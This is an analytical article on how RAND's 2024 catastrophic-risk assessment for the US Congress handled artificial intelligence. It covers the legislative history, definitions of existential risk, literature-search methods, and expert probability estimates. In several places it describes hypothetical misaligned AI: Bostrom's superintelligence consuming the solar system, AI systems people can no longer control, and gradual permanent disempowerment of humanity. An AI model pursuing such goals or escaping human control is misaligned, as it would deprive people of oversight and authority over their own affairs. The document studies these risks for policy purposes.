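# Artificial intelligence in RAND's Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment for the US Congress

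## What is the assessment, and who produced it?

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), is a report from the research organisation RAND on six dangers that could set human civilisation back or end it: artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war, severe pandemics, extreme climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid or comet impacts. RAND wrote it for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of DHS that deals with disasters. Congress had required both to coordinate an assessment of such risks in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 ("the Act").

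RAND's Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment concludes that AI has no physical force of its own, and that its main danger is making other catastrophes, such as nuclear war and pandemics, more likely or more severe. It adds that AI might also leave people without control over their own affairs. The assessment calls the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain, meaning that analysts do not know or cannot agree on the right models or the odds. It found no compelling evidence that AI could take over from humans within the next 30 years.

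### RAND, HSOAC and DHS

RAND is an American nonprofit that has done studies for the US Air Force since 1946. Much of its government work goes through federally funded research and development centres, which the government pays for and outside organisations run, so that departments can get analysis from people who are not their own staff. RAND runs three of these centres for the defence department and one, the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center (HSOAC), for DHS. A 2002 law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security set up such centres. In October 2016, DHS chose RAND to run the new centre under a five-year contract worth up to $494.7 million (RAND 2016).

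HSOAC takes on research one task at a time, by mutual consent with DHS, and the assessment was one such task. The DHS Science and Technology Directorate and FEMA jointly requested it, and the directorate sponsored it.

The government paid for the report, but it is a RAND document and presents RAND's views. DHS commissioned it without endorsing it, and Willis and colleagues state at the front that the results "do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy". The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), a commentary that appeared about two weeks after the report, mistakenly names DHS as the publisher. Citing the AI chapter as the US government's view of AI is a similar mistake.

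The assessment came from a disaster management programme in RAND's Homeland Security Research Division, which runs HSOAC. RAND's specialist work on AI belongs to a separate division, Global and Emerging Risks, which has a Center on AI, Security, and Technology and a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. The two divisions had some contact, and the assessment thanks Sella Nevo, the director of the AI security centre, for introductions to other scholars of catastrophic risk. It also thanks Jason Matheny of RAND, who wrote a 2007 paper on reducing the risk of human extinction, for advice.

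### The authors and the chapters

Nineteen people put their names to the report. Henry Willis and Anu Narayanan led the project, and each hazard had its own small team:

| Chapter | Hazard | Team |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Supervolcanoes | Emmi Yonekura, Tom LaTourrette, Dahlia Anne Goldfeld |
| 5 | Asteroid and comet impacts | Jan Osburg |
| 6 | Severe pandemics | Daniel Gerstein, Bianca Espinosa |
| 7 | Rapid and severe climate change | Benjamin Lee Preston, Kristin Van Abel |
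| 8 | Nuclear war | Edward Geist, Alvin Moon |
| 9 | Artificial intelligence | Nidhi Kalra, Emily Lathrop |

Chapter 1 introduces the study, chapter 2 explains what "catastrophic" and "existential" mean, and chapter 3 describes the methods of risk analysis. Each hazard chapter starts with an overview table, then covers the causes of the risk, its likelihood and consequences, and what people have done or could do about it. The material on AI takes up sixteen pages. Chapter 10 compares the six hazards and gives the recommendations. Three appendices contain the literature search, a glossary and the works cited.

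Kalra and Lathrop could draw on others on the team. Geist, who covered nuclear war, had written a book on AI and nuclear deterrence, and the AI chapter cites it several times. Robert Lempert, who helped cover themes common to all the hazards, co-wrote the book from which the chapter takes its definition of deep uncertainty.

Debra Knopman and Baruch Fischhoff peer-reviewed the report. Fischhoff has studied how people perceive and rank risks, and the report cites several of his papers. Two reviewers is not many for a report that covers fields as different as volcanology and machine learning.

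The teams searched for published, unclassified studies and summarised them. They did no experiments and built no new models, so the dates of the search are important.

### Dates

- 23 December 2022: President Biden signs the Act, as part of the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2023.
- 11 September 2023: the team runs its searches of the research databases, for work published since January 2013.
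- Late October 2024: RAND publishes the report. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), a newsletter of 31 October, has it as new.

More than thirteen months passed between the search and publication, a delay that matters for AI but hardly for supervolcanoes. The assessment does include some later material added by hand, such as a speech on AI that Vice President Kamala Harris gave in November 2023. The AI chapter's examples of language models are BERT, Llama, GPT-4 and PaLM, all from 2023 or earlier.

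### AI, AGI and misalignment

Willis and colleagues use "AI" for computer systems that perform tasks at or near the human level, such as recognising images and speech, solving problems, making decisions and learning. They also quote the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, whose wider definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes everything from a program that forecasts electricity demand to a chatbot. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

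Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of cognitive tasks. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* warns that the concept is not well defined. It contrasts AGI with existing systems, which it calls narrow because each works in a single domain, such as classifying images. That contrast was already doubtful at the time, since the previous paragraph describes large language models as general-purpose and able to do many tasks for which nobody explicitly trained them.

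An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from what people want. The report's glossary has an entry for the "alignment problem", which is the problem of making sure that the two match. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early illustration in *Existential Risks* (2002). People build a superintelligence, a machine far beyond them in intellect, and ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. This doesn't require malice, because the machine is carrying out an instruction that left out everything else people care about.

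In their summary chart, Willis and colleagues show "unaligned artificial general intelligence", the most extreme form of this worry, separately from "AI's effects on existing risks".

### Two meanings of existential risk

The Act covers global catastrophic risk and existential risk. Congress defined global catastrophic risk, the broader category, in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Existential risk is limited to "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction".

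Philosophers tend to use "existential risk" more broadly. Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that it would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world in which human life goes on and can never develop further would qualify, but a world war with conventional weapons would not, because humanity could eventually recover.

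Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, later made extinction one of four classes of existential risk. The others are permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity; flawed realisation, in which it reaches maturity in a way that is dismal and beyond repair; and subsequent ruination, in which a good start comes to a permanently bad end. Bostrom also complained that most discussion until then had been about extinction alone, and Congress still considered only extinction nine years later. Toby Ord, another philosopher whom Willis and colleagues quote, defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", and includes a whole world locked under a totalitarian regime.

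The choice of definition matters much more for AI than for asteroids. Suppose that AI systems come to run the world's economy, armed forces and governments, and that people are alive, perhaps even comfortable, but can never take back control. Under the Act, this is not an existential catastrophe, because humans have not gone extinct. Under Bostrom's definition it is one, provided that the loss of control permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. It could still be a global catastrophe under the Act, but only if civilisation had suffered significant harm or a setback, which is less clear if people are living comfortably.

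Writers on AI risk mostly agree with Bostrom and Ord here, with some hedging. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) takes as a premise that the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, but grants that one can question this. The paper defines such a catastrophe by how much value the futures still open to civilisation would hold, so someone who expected AI systems to run the world well could accept the definition and reject the premise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes "AI extinction risk", the death of all humans, from "existential AI risk", which also includes permanent disempowerment and a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover. The Act uses "existential risk" to mean what that paper calls extinction risk.

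Although the Act's definition is narrower than Bostrom's in other respects, it could cover an outcome that his does not. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not the species *Homo sapiens*. If people used technology to change themselves into a different species, he would not necessarily see a catastrophe and might even welcome the change, but it could count as human extinction under a literal reading of the Act. Willis and colleagues noticed similar difficulties. They ask whether humanity would continue if people uploaded their minds to computers, and they mention research that treats humans as extinct once fewer than 5,000 are left.

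The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment sets out the Act's definition but does not follow it strictly. The same chapter describes existential risk as involving a "permanent, unrecoverable end of human potential", which is Bostrom's idea rather than Congress's, so readers have to check which meaning of "existential" the report is using. The assessment also judges both catastrophic and existential risks by their effects on well-being and the stability of institutions, not only by the number of deaths.

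This doesn't exclude any AI scenario from the study, since the Act covers both sizes of disaster, but it does affect how grave a scenario sounds. A permanent loss of human control to AI gets the lesser of the Act's two labels, though many researchers rank it alongside extinction.

### Slow harms

Willis and colleagues count both sudden and slow-building catastrophes as global catastrophic risks. An asteroid might bring catastrophe quickly, they point out, whereas the continued integration of AI into critical infrastructure might bring down civilisation through harms that build up over a long time. Including slow harms is their interpretation. Congress wrote of "events or incidents", which suggests something sudden, but the Act's definition does not specify how quickly the harm must occur.

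A paper for the United Nations disaster office uses a stricter definition of a global catastrophe, requiring more than 10 million deaths or more than $10 trillion in damage. The RAND researchers object that this definition seems to leave out gradual processes, and that it ignores damage to government or to the quality of life. They kept the threshold as one measure among several.

Willis and colleagues define the collapse of civilisation as a "relatively rapid" process of social and political breakdown, generally with large numbers of deaths. That fits a slow build-up only if the breakdown itself is quick, as when a power grid gets a little more fragile each year and then fails. Some AI scenarios don't end that way. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risks, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that permanent disempowerment need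 not begin with an acute disaster. People could hand over one decision after another without a sudden breakdown. Willis and colleagues list the disempowerment of human decision-making among AI's slower-moving risks, so they plainly meant to cover this case, but it would be a global catastrophe that didn't meet their definition of collapse.

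## What did Congress order, and how did AI come to be included?

In the Act, Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risk and gave examples of threats, the last of which was "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". The Act does not mention artificial intelligence. AI became one of the six hazards because the people who commissioned and wrote the assessment took "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology. That reading was reasonable because the bill's sponsors had spoken about AI.

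### From bill to law

Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the bill, S. 4488, on 23 June 2022. It went to the Senate's homeland security committee, which Peters chaired and on which Portman was the senior Republican. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) required the President to set up an interagency committee within 90 days. FEMA's deputy administrator for resilience and a representative of the President would co-chair it. With the committee's help, the President would send Congress an assessment within a year. The President would also report on whether the government could keep running through such disasters, write a strategy for looking after the population, and have DHS test that strategy in a national exercise.

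Two House Republicans took up the idea that summer. Mark Green of Tennessee proposed adding almost the same text to the House's annual defence bill. His proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117–54* (2022), was drafted on 5 July. Michael McCaul of Texas introduced a companion bill, H.R. 8574, on 28 July. It went to a subcommittee the next day, the last major action listed on ProPublica's tracking page for the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022).

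The Senate homeland security committee considered S. 4488 on 3 August. Portman and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, offered a rewritten version that incorporated drafting advice from government agencies. The committee approved it by voice vote, so there is no record of how each senator voted. The version sent to the full Senate kept the interagency committee and added a requirement for a new assessment every ten years.

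Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, and members often attach smaller bills to it. Peters and Portman did this on 11 October, when they filed a package of homeland security measures as an amendment. The text printed in the Congressional Record (2022) drops the interagency committee and assigns the assessment to the Secretary of Homeland Security alone, after consulting other departments. The final law, which President Biden signed on 23 December, assigns it jointly to the Secretary and the head of FEMA.

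| | Bill, June | Committee version, August | Amendment, October | Law, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | President, with an interagency committee | President, with an interagency committee | DHS Secretary | DHS Secretary and FEMA administrator |
| Repeat assessments | None | Every 10 years | Every 10 years | Every 10 years |
| Forecast of how risk will change | Next 30 years | Next 30 years | Next 30 years | Next 10 years |
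| Review of intelligence and early warning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deadline for the strategy | One year | None | None | None |
| Assessment must be unclassified | Yes | Yes | No such rule | No such rule |
| Names AI as a threat | No | No | No | No |

It's not clear why the sponsors gave up the interagency committee. The Senate committee's report on S. 4488, published on 13 December, ten days before the law was enacted, still described the August version. The report is therefore good evidence of what the sponsors originally wanted, but not of the reasons for the later changes.

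Those changes made the project more of a disaster-planning exercise. The White House would have led the work under the June bill, but the law leaves the Secretary to get cooperation from other cabinet departments. A closing provision in the U.S. Code limits the Secretary's new authority under the Act to coordinating and facilitating the assessments and reports. The Director of National Intelligence would have had a seat on the proposed committee but is not on the final list of officials to involve. That omission matters more for AI than for asteroids, since much of what foreign armed forces and laboratories do with AI is secret.

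Congress also lowered the threshold for what counts as a threat. In the June bill, a "global catastrophic and existential threat" had to be able to seriously harm or destroy civilisation worldwide, or cause extinction. The enacted definition omits extinction and adds "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". An AI-assisted cyberattack that disabled the power grid could meet this definition without endangering humanity as a whole.

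### What the sponsors said about AI

Supporters of the bill mostly argued that nobody in government looked at these dangers together. According to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2022), agencies dealt with each threat separately, with different priorities and resources, and the government, which had never made a coordinated assessment of the catastrophic risks facing the country, had no plan for them.

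AI was a small part of the official explanation of the bill. In its report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2022) listed weapons of mass destruction, climate change, ecological collapse, pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes. It then included one sentence on AI as an example of a technology that people might abuse in a way that poses a catastrophic risk, citing a 2021 report by the Global Challenges Foundation, a nonprofit that studies such risks. The committee also cited the National Intelligence Council's view that technology both creates existential risks and helps to reduce them.

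"Abused" suggests a person using AI to do harm, and doesn't obviously cover a system that goes wrong by itself. The sponsors may have had both in mind. In *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, their announcement of the committee vote, they included AI among the risks that the bill would help to counter. Another press release gave "AI systems gone awry" as an example of an unlikely catastrophe for which the government should prepare. (The sponsors' announcements call the bill the Global Catastrophic Risk *Mitigation* Act, which can make them hard to match with the law.)

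The law is broader than the committee's one sentence about it, covering "intentional or accidental" threats from "use and development". It would cover a terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen and a laboratory that lost control of a system it was still training.

The sponsors were not trying to regulate AI. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, found that S. 4488 placed no mandates on companies or on state and local governments. It expected no effect on direct spending and an insignificant effect on revenue, between zero and $500,000 over ten years. It did not estimate how much agencies would need from later budgets to do the work. The committee agreed that the bill would have no regulatory impact. These judgements concern the August version, but the enacted text also places no requirements on AI developers and authorises no money for the assessment.

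### What the law requires

The Secretary and the FEMA administrator must first coordinate an assessment with senior designees of 16 named groups of officials, and anyone else they think appropriate. The groups include the President's national security and science advisers, the FBI, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency. None of the 16 has AI in its title. The groups closest to the subject are probably the President's science office, the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's under secretary for standards and technology.

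Next, the Secretary sends a report to four congressional committees, two in each chamber, within one year of the Act and every ten years after that. The U.S. Code lists what each report must contain:

- expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences
- analyses of the most worrying individual threats, with the likelihood and consequences of each "where reasonably feasible and credible", and the uncertainties
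- a comprehensive list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones
- technical assessments and plain explanations of the risks, and of what makes them more or less likely or severe
- an account of what limits the Secretary's ability to assess the risks, and how research, resources or new powers could help
- a forecast of whether and why risk is likely to rise or fall significantly in the next ten years, in words and in numbers
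- proposals for how the government could assess these risks better in future
- recommendations for legislation to support such assessments, where appropriate
- anything else that the Secretary considers appropriate.

While preparing the report, the Secretary must regularly consult experts on each of the example threats. This requirement repeats the phrase about emerging technologies, so the Secretary must consult experts on those too.

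The exception for estimates that aren't feasible or credible gave RAND a legal basis for not putting a number on the risk from AI. But the exception covers only individual threats, not the total chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can work out without at least a rough figure for AI's share.

RAND took on only some of the work the Act called for. Willis and colleagues list the activities they undertook, and an estimate of total risk isn't among them. They looked for catastrophic scenarios within the six threats they had been given, rather than compiling a comprehensive list of threats. A danger outside those six, such as a severe solar storm, would be left out however likely it was. Peters had used solar flares as one of his examples when promoting the bill in *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, though neither the June bill nor the law mentions them.

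After the report, the Secretary must add a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe to each of the Federal Interagency Operational Plans, which set out how federal agencies work together in an emergency. The strategy must cover basic needs such as food, water and shelter, and help people prepare for a time when government relief might not arrive. Congress told the planners to assume that infrastructure would be destroyed or offline at several levels, that state and local governments would barely be working, and that the armed forces would be unable to help much.

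FEMA must then lead a national exercise to test the strategy within a year of its addition to the plans. The Secretary must recommend to Congress what preparations and further legal powers the strategy needs, and must report on the exercise within a year of holding it. But the law sets no deadline for adding the strategy, so until DHS adds it, neither the exercise nor the report on it has a due date. The June bill had allowed one year for adding the strategy, but the committee removed that limit in August.

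This part of the Act is about coping with a catastrophe after it happens. That makes sense for a supervolcano, which nobody can stop. It would also help if AI caused a pandemic or ruined a power grid, since people would need food and water whatever the cause. But it would be of little use against an AI system that people could no longer control, or a gradual loss of human authority while basic services kept running.

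### How "emerging technologies" became AI

Congress could have named AI in the catastrophic risk bill but used the term "emerging technologies" instead. The October package from Peters and Portman also contained an "Advancing American AI Act", about the government's own use of the technology, which does refer to artificial intelligence by name. The catastrophic risk bill kept "emerging technologies" in every version, though its drafters changed much of the text around it. None of the eleven definitions in the catastrophic risk Act explains the term.

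Because the law requires a new assessment every ten years, it needs an open term that can cover technologies nobody has thought of yet. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, an article supporting the bill, pointed out that it is hard to forecast which technologies will emerge and what they will be able to do. It gave the example of nuclear weapons, which were only a possibility when Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 but could destroy civilisation a couple of decades later. The drawback of an open term is that somebody else has to decide what it means for each assessment.

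The best evidence of who decided to include AI is in the assessment's preface, where Willis and colleagues write that the DHS Science and Technology Directorate and FEMA asked for an assessment "with a focus on" AI and the other five hazards. This suggests that the government chose AI before RAND began work. RAND may still have had a say, since its centre accepts tasks from DHS by mutual consent.

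Chapter 1 makes the choice harder to see by listing AI first among six threats "identified in the GCRMA", the researchers' abbreviation for the Act. Footnote 3 says that the Act refers to emerging technologies, and that the assessment "focuses on the development of AI and advances in synthetic biology". The footnote adds that synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, comes under pandemics, but it gives no reason for choosing these two technologies.

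AI was probably included partly because it was the only emerging technology the Senate committee named, so anyone checking what Congress meant would have found it in the committee's report. Public attention probably helped too. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about three weeks before the Act became law, and AI was prominent in public debate when RAND's team searched the literature in September 2023. The committee's report doesn't mention synthetic biology, but an engineered virus fits easily into a chapter on pandemics.

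Still, the wording could cover much more. It could include cyberattacks like those the Federation of American Scientists described, in which Russian intelligence officers gained remote access to critical infrastructure, including an American nuclear power plant, where they planted malware. Other candidates are nanotechnology and quantum computers that could break the encryption banks and armed forces rely on. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, might qualify too, since an experiment that went wrong could be an accidental threat from an emerging technology. RAND mentions it, but as a possible way to reduce the harm from climate change and supervolcanoes. DHS and RAND narrowed this broad category to AI, which got its own chapter, and a second technology, which they covered in the chapter on pandemics.

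Congress asked about emerging technologies, and DHS and FEMA asked about AI. Some accounts leave out the agencies' role. In The Honest Broker, Roger Pielke Jr. wrote that Congress had requested a focus on six areas, and listed "the use and development of artificial intelligence" as the first. The mistake is easy to make because chapter 1 of the RAND report says much the same thing, and the correction appears only in a footnote.

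Congress decided that new technologies could be dangerous enough to list with nuclear war, but not that AI was the most dangerous of them. The AI chapter is therefore limited evidence of what Congress thought about AI.

### The deadline

The first report to Congress was due by 23 December 2023. RAND's team searched the literature less than four months before the deadline, and RAND published the assessment ten months after it.

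The deadline applied to the Secretary of Homeland Security, though, and RAND's report didn't fulfill that duty. Willis and colleagues describe their work as useful for "informing FEMA's response" to the Act, which implies that the response would be separate. A full response would also have to include things that RAND did not set out to provide, such as the estimate of total risk. The RAND report doesn't establish whether DHS sent Congress such a response. DHS could have done so without publishing it, because the final law dropped the requirement for an unclassified report and lists only the four committees as recipients.

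If the ten years run from the first deadline, the next report is due in December 2033. PolicyRisk's *Report Required*, an unofficial copy of this part of the Code dated September 2026, still has the ten-year interval and refers to emerging technologies without naming AI. Pielke recommended an update every year or two. Ten years may be fine for supervolcanoes, but it is very long for AI. The law does not stop DHS from reporting sooner.

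## How did RAND assess the risks, and why did it give no probability for AI?

RAND's teams worked from published research and answered the same set of questions about each of the six hazards. They focused less on the probability of a catastrophe than on how it could happen and how good the evidence was. For AI, they reported the results of several expert surveys but did not endorse a probability, because they thought the evidence was too limited to support one.

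### The literature search

The team searched three large indexes of academic journals (Web of Science, Scopus and Academic Search Complete) and an index of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. They searched for policy documents in two specialist collections and, using Google, on government websites.

Willis and colleagues print the journal and preprint searches in full in an appendix, so readers can follow how a huge field shrank to a short reading list. For AI, the steps in Web of Science were:

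- 829,733 records mentioned AI or a related term, such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT".
- 47,532 of those records also contained a term that suggested danger, such as "weapon", "takeover", "attack" or "intelligence explosion".
- A separate search, for papers that dealt with risk and also mentioned some kind of global catastrophe, found 3,669 articles and reviews in English from 2013 to 2023.
- 88 of those 3,669 papers were also among the 47,532 on the dangers of AI.

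The same steps for the other hazards, and in the other indexes, gave these totals:

| Hazard | Web of Science | Scopus | Academic Search Complete | Preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 251 | 195 | 21 | 4 |
| Asteroids and comets | 178 | 88 | 9 | 3 |
| Nuclear war | 114 | 112 | 30 | 6 |
| Pandemics | 108 | 99 | 29 | 5 |
| AI | 88 | 63 | 21 | 16 |
| Supervolcanoes | 16 | 10 | 2 | "??" |

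AI ranks fifth of the six risks by number of papers in the two largest journal indexes but first among preprints, with 16 of the 27 papers the team found there. People who write about AI catastrophe often publish without waiting for a journal, so a search that relies mainly on journals will understate how much has been written on the subject.

The counts are rough in other ways too. The asteroid search included "NEO*", for near-Earth objects, and the asterisk matches any ending, so the search would also have picked up papers on neonatal care. That probably helps explain why it began with 1.36 million records. For Academic Search Complete, the appendix gives a combined total of 309 papers, but its counts for the six hazards add up to only 112, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

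A gap in the search terms affects AI more than most hazards. The filter kept only papers that contained a phrase from a long list, which included "existential catastrophe", "existential threat" and "extinction risk" but not "existential risk", the usual term in writing about AI. It would have excluded a paper whose title, abstract and keywords used that term but none of the listed phrases.

The filter also let through only articles and reviews. This excluded conference papers, in which machine-learning researchers publish much of their work, and the reports in which AI companies describe tests of their own models. Because peer review is slow, many of the articles published by September 2023 must have dealt with systems older than ChatGPT, which was then less than a year old.

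Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop, who wrote the AI chapter, also cite sources from outside the search results, including preprints, news articles, and a RAND study of AI and biological attacks that came out the month after the search. This made the chapter more current, but including the newest material depended on someone on the team knowing about it.

### The questions and the four kinds of harm

Each team described the risk's causes, consequences and possible remedies, the different ways events might unfold, the uncertainties, the timing, and how the risk might change over the next decade. It also rated the quality of the evidence.

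Willis and colleagues sorted the consequences into four categories:

| Kind of harm | Scale |
|---|---|
| Mortality (deaths within a few years) | Millions or fewer; tens of millions; hundreds of millions; billions or more |
| Ecosystem instability | Less than significant damage; significant damage; a shift to a fundamentally different state; destruction |
| Societal instability | Economic losses "of varying extents"; governance failures "of varying degrees" |
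| Reduced human capability | Less than significant loss; significant loss; complete loss of all capabilities |

For harms other than deaths, the assessment also rates geographic extent, from regional to global, and duration, from months or years to centuries.

The researchers looked beyond deaths because they thought an event that killed few people could still be a catastrophe if it brought government and social life to a halt. The fourth category comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who lists what people need to be able to do and be to live well. RAND used three items from her list: bodily health and integrity, affiliation with other people, and control over one's environment. A loss of human control to AI would fit under the last of these, even if nobody died.

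RAND's researchers also found it the hardest category to define. They decided not to measure it precisely, because that would require defining what it means to be human. The scale for societal instability has no fixed levels either, so it can't show whether an AI failure that wrecked the banking system would be worse than one that corrupted elections. Edward Geist and Alvin Moon could use the mortality scale for nuclear war, which they expect would kill tens or hundreds of millions of people. The overview table for AI doesn't place AI on any of the scales.

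RAND's decision to concentrate on direct effects in the hazard chapters also fits AI badly, although RAND acknowledges that indirect effects deserve attention too. The focus works for an asteroid, which does most of its damage by hitting the Earth. But RAND's main finding about AI is that it makes other catastrophes more likely or more severe, which is almost by definition an indirect effect.

### Storylines, net risk and confidence

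Instead of making a calculation, the teams wrote what some risk researchers call storylines, accounts of how one event could lead to another and end in catastrophe. In an example from the AI chapter, a system that advises military leaders wrongly reports an incoming nuclear strike, and a leader orders retaliation. An analyst can ask whether a government would install such a system, how often it would raise a false alarm, and whether the leader would believe it. Some questions are easier to answer than others, and each points to a step where someone could intervene. For instance, a government could require a second, independent warning before anyone acted.

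Willis and colleagues rightly add that people tend to think about risk in terms of events, so a story is easier to take in than a probability. But extra detail tends to make a story more convincing, even though every extra condition makes it less likely. A reader of the false-alarm example can't tell whether it would happen once in a century or once in a million years.

Net risk is the risk that remains after accounting for the benefits of whatever causes it and any efforts to reduce it. Unlike supervolcanoes, AI has benefits, and the researchers say that people should weigh its harms against them. Some of these benefits reduce other catastrophic risks, such as earlier detection of a pandemic or an asteroid. Others, such as cheaper services, are harder to weigh against a small chance of disaster. Working out a net risk requires a rough idea of the size of both the harms and the benefits,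 which the AI chapter doesn't provide.

The report also separates confidence from probability. RAND has high confidence that extinction would be permanent, and medium confidence in its knowledge of recovery from catastrophes, since history offers some examples. It has low confidence in its understanding of how a catastrophe might grow into the collapse of civilisation. RAND warns in a footnote that low confidence "is not a proxy for low probability" and means that the current understanding could easily change. The finding that there is no compelling evidence of an AI takeover within 30 years is therefore not the same as evidence that one is unlikely.

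### Deep uncertainty

Kalra and Lathrop use a definition of deep uncertainty that covers three things analysts may not know, or the parties to a decision may not agree on: how the important causes fit together, how likely the different possibilities are, and how good or bad the outcomes would be.

AI meets all three conditions. Researchers disagree about whether larger models will keep improving and whether more capable systems will be harder to control. They have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate odds. They also disagree about whether a comfortable world run by AI systems would be a catastrophe.

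Willis and colleagues apply the label to AI because the likelihood of the underlying catastrophes, such as nuclear war, is already deeply uncertain, and they see no reason to think that AI makes it easier to predict. Both points are fair, but they don't rule out estimating what AI adds. Even if nobody knows the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic, experts might have grounds for thinking that AI would double it, because they can estimate a ratio without knowing the starting figure. If the main danger of AI is that it amplifies other risks, planners need that ratio most.

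The report's vocabulary makes the problem sound more hopeless than it is. Risk analysts generally use "aleatory" for chance that research can't remove, as with a roll of dice, and "epistemic" for ignorance that research can reduce. RAND's method chapter nearly reverses these meanings. It uses "epistemic" for uncertainty about things that are "both unknown and not knowable", such as the likelihood of nuclear war. But it then says that research can sometimes make such things known, and the AI chapter calls for more research to reduce uncertainty, so RAND evidently thinks that people can learn more about the risk from AI.

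### The two arguments against relying on probabilities

Willis and colleagues expected some readers to want probabilities and explained why they had not built the assessment around them. Their first reason is that the evidence is sparse. AI is new, supereruptions are rare and long past, and extreme climate change depends on processes that scientists don't understand well. Analysts often fill such gaps with structured elicitation, a careful procedure for collecting experts' estimates. Willis and colleagues thought this would probably not be enough for very new or poorly understood risks, and they expected to have low confidence in any estimate "for the foreseeable future".

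The second argument is that comparing the six hazards mainly by their probabilities would hide more than it revealed, because the hazards are too different. Supervolcanoes and asteroids are natural and very old. Pandemics, climate change and nuclear war involve human activities that have gone on for decades or centuries. AI is a new product of people pursuing their own goals.

Neither argument rules out numbers, and on its sales page RAND advertises the report by Willis and colleagues as giving estimates of likelihood and consequences "where feasible". Sparse evidence is a good reason to give a wide range and label it as weak, but not to treat AI differently from nuclear war, since nobody has data on how global nuclear wars start either. Geist and Moon quote a National Academies study that makes this point, then print a table of other people's forecasts.

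One of those forecasts comes from Martin Hellman, a mathematician, who puts the chance of nuclear war at around 1% a year, with a range from 0.3% to 3%. If the chance stays at 1% for the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, the cumulative chance is 1 − 0.99^77, or about 54%, the figure in RAND's table. The ends of his range would give about 21% and 90%. That range is very wide, but even at its low end, nuclear war is likely enough to plan for.

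The argument based on how different the risks are seems weaker. Probability is useful partly because it puts different things on a common scale, as when an insurer covers the same house against fire and flood. The report already describes in words whether a danger is sudden or gradual and whether anyone can prevent it. A single number on its own would hide those features, but a range of estimates alongside the descriptions would not have hidden them.

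### What the AI chapter left out

In the one paragraph with figures for AI, Kalra and Lathrop report that machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median probability of 5% that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", for example human extinction. The median was also 5% in a 2016 survey and 2% in a similar one in 2019. These surveys had between 296 and 559 respondents. The question had no end date, so the answers can't be used directly in a forecast for any particular year.

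The paragraph ends with another study, in which 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, estimated a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050. RAND gives no footnote for the study, but it is almost certainly the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Geist and Moon cite the tournament by name when they discuss nuclear war.

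It brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events a year or so ahead. In a summary that the institute co-wrote, Hadshar gives 5% as the median of the 30 AI experts who answered the question about 2050. The median for 88 superforecasters was 0.73%. (The summary's introduction counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered this question, so the two totals must be the wrong way round. That would make 80 the number of experts, as in RAND's sentence.)

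So if this is the study that Kalra and Lathrop meant, they attributed the view of 30 AI specialists to a group of 80 and left out the superforecasters, whose figure was about a seventh as high. The nuclear chapter gives both groups. A matching table for AI was easy to make from the same tournament:

| Outcome | AI: AI experts | AI: superforecasters | Nuclear: nuclear experts | Nuclear: superforecasters |
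|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 3.4% | 1.83% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 8% | 4% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 0.55% | 0.074% |

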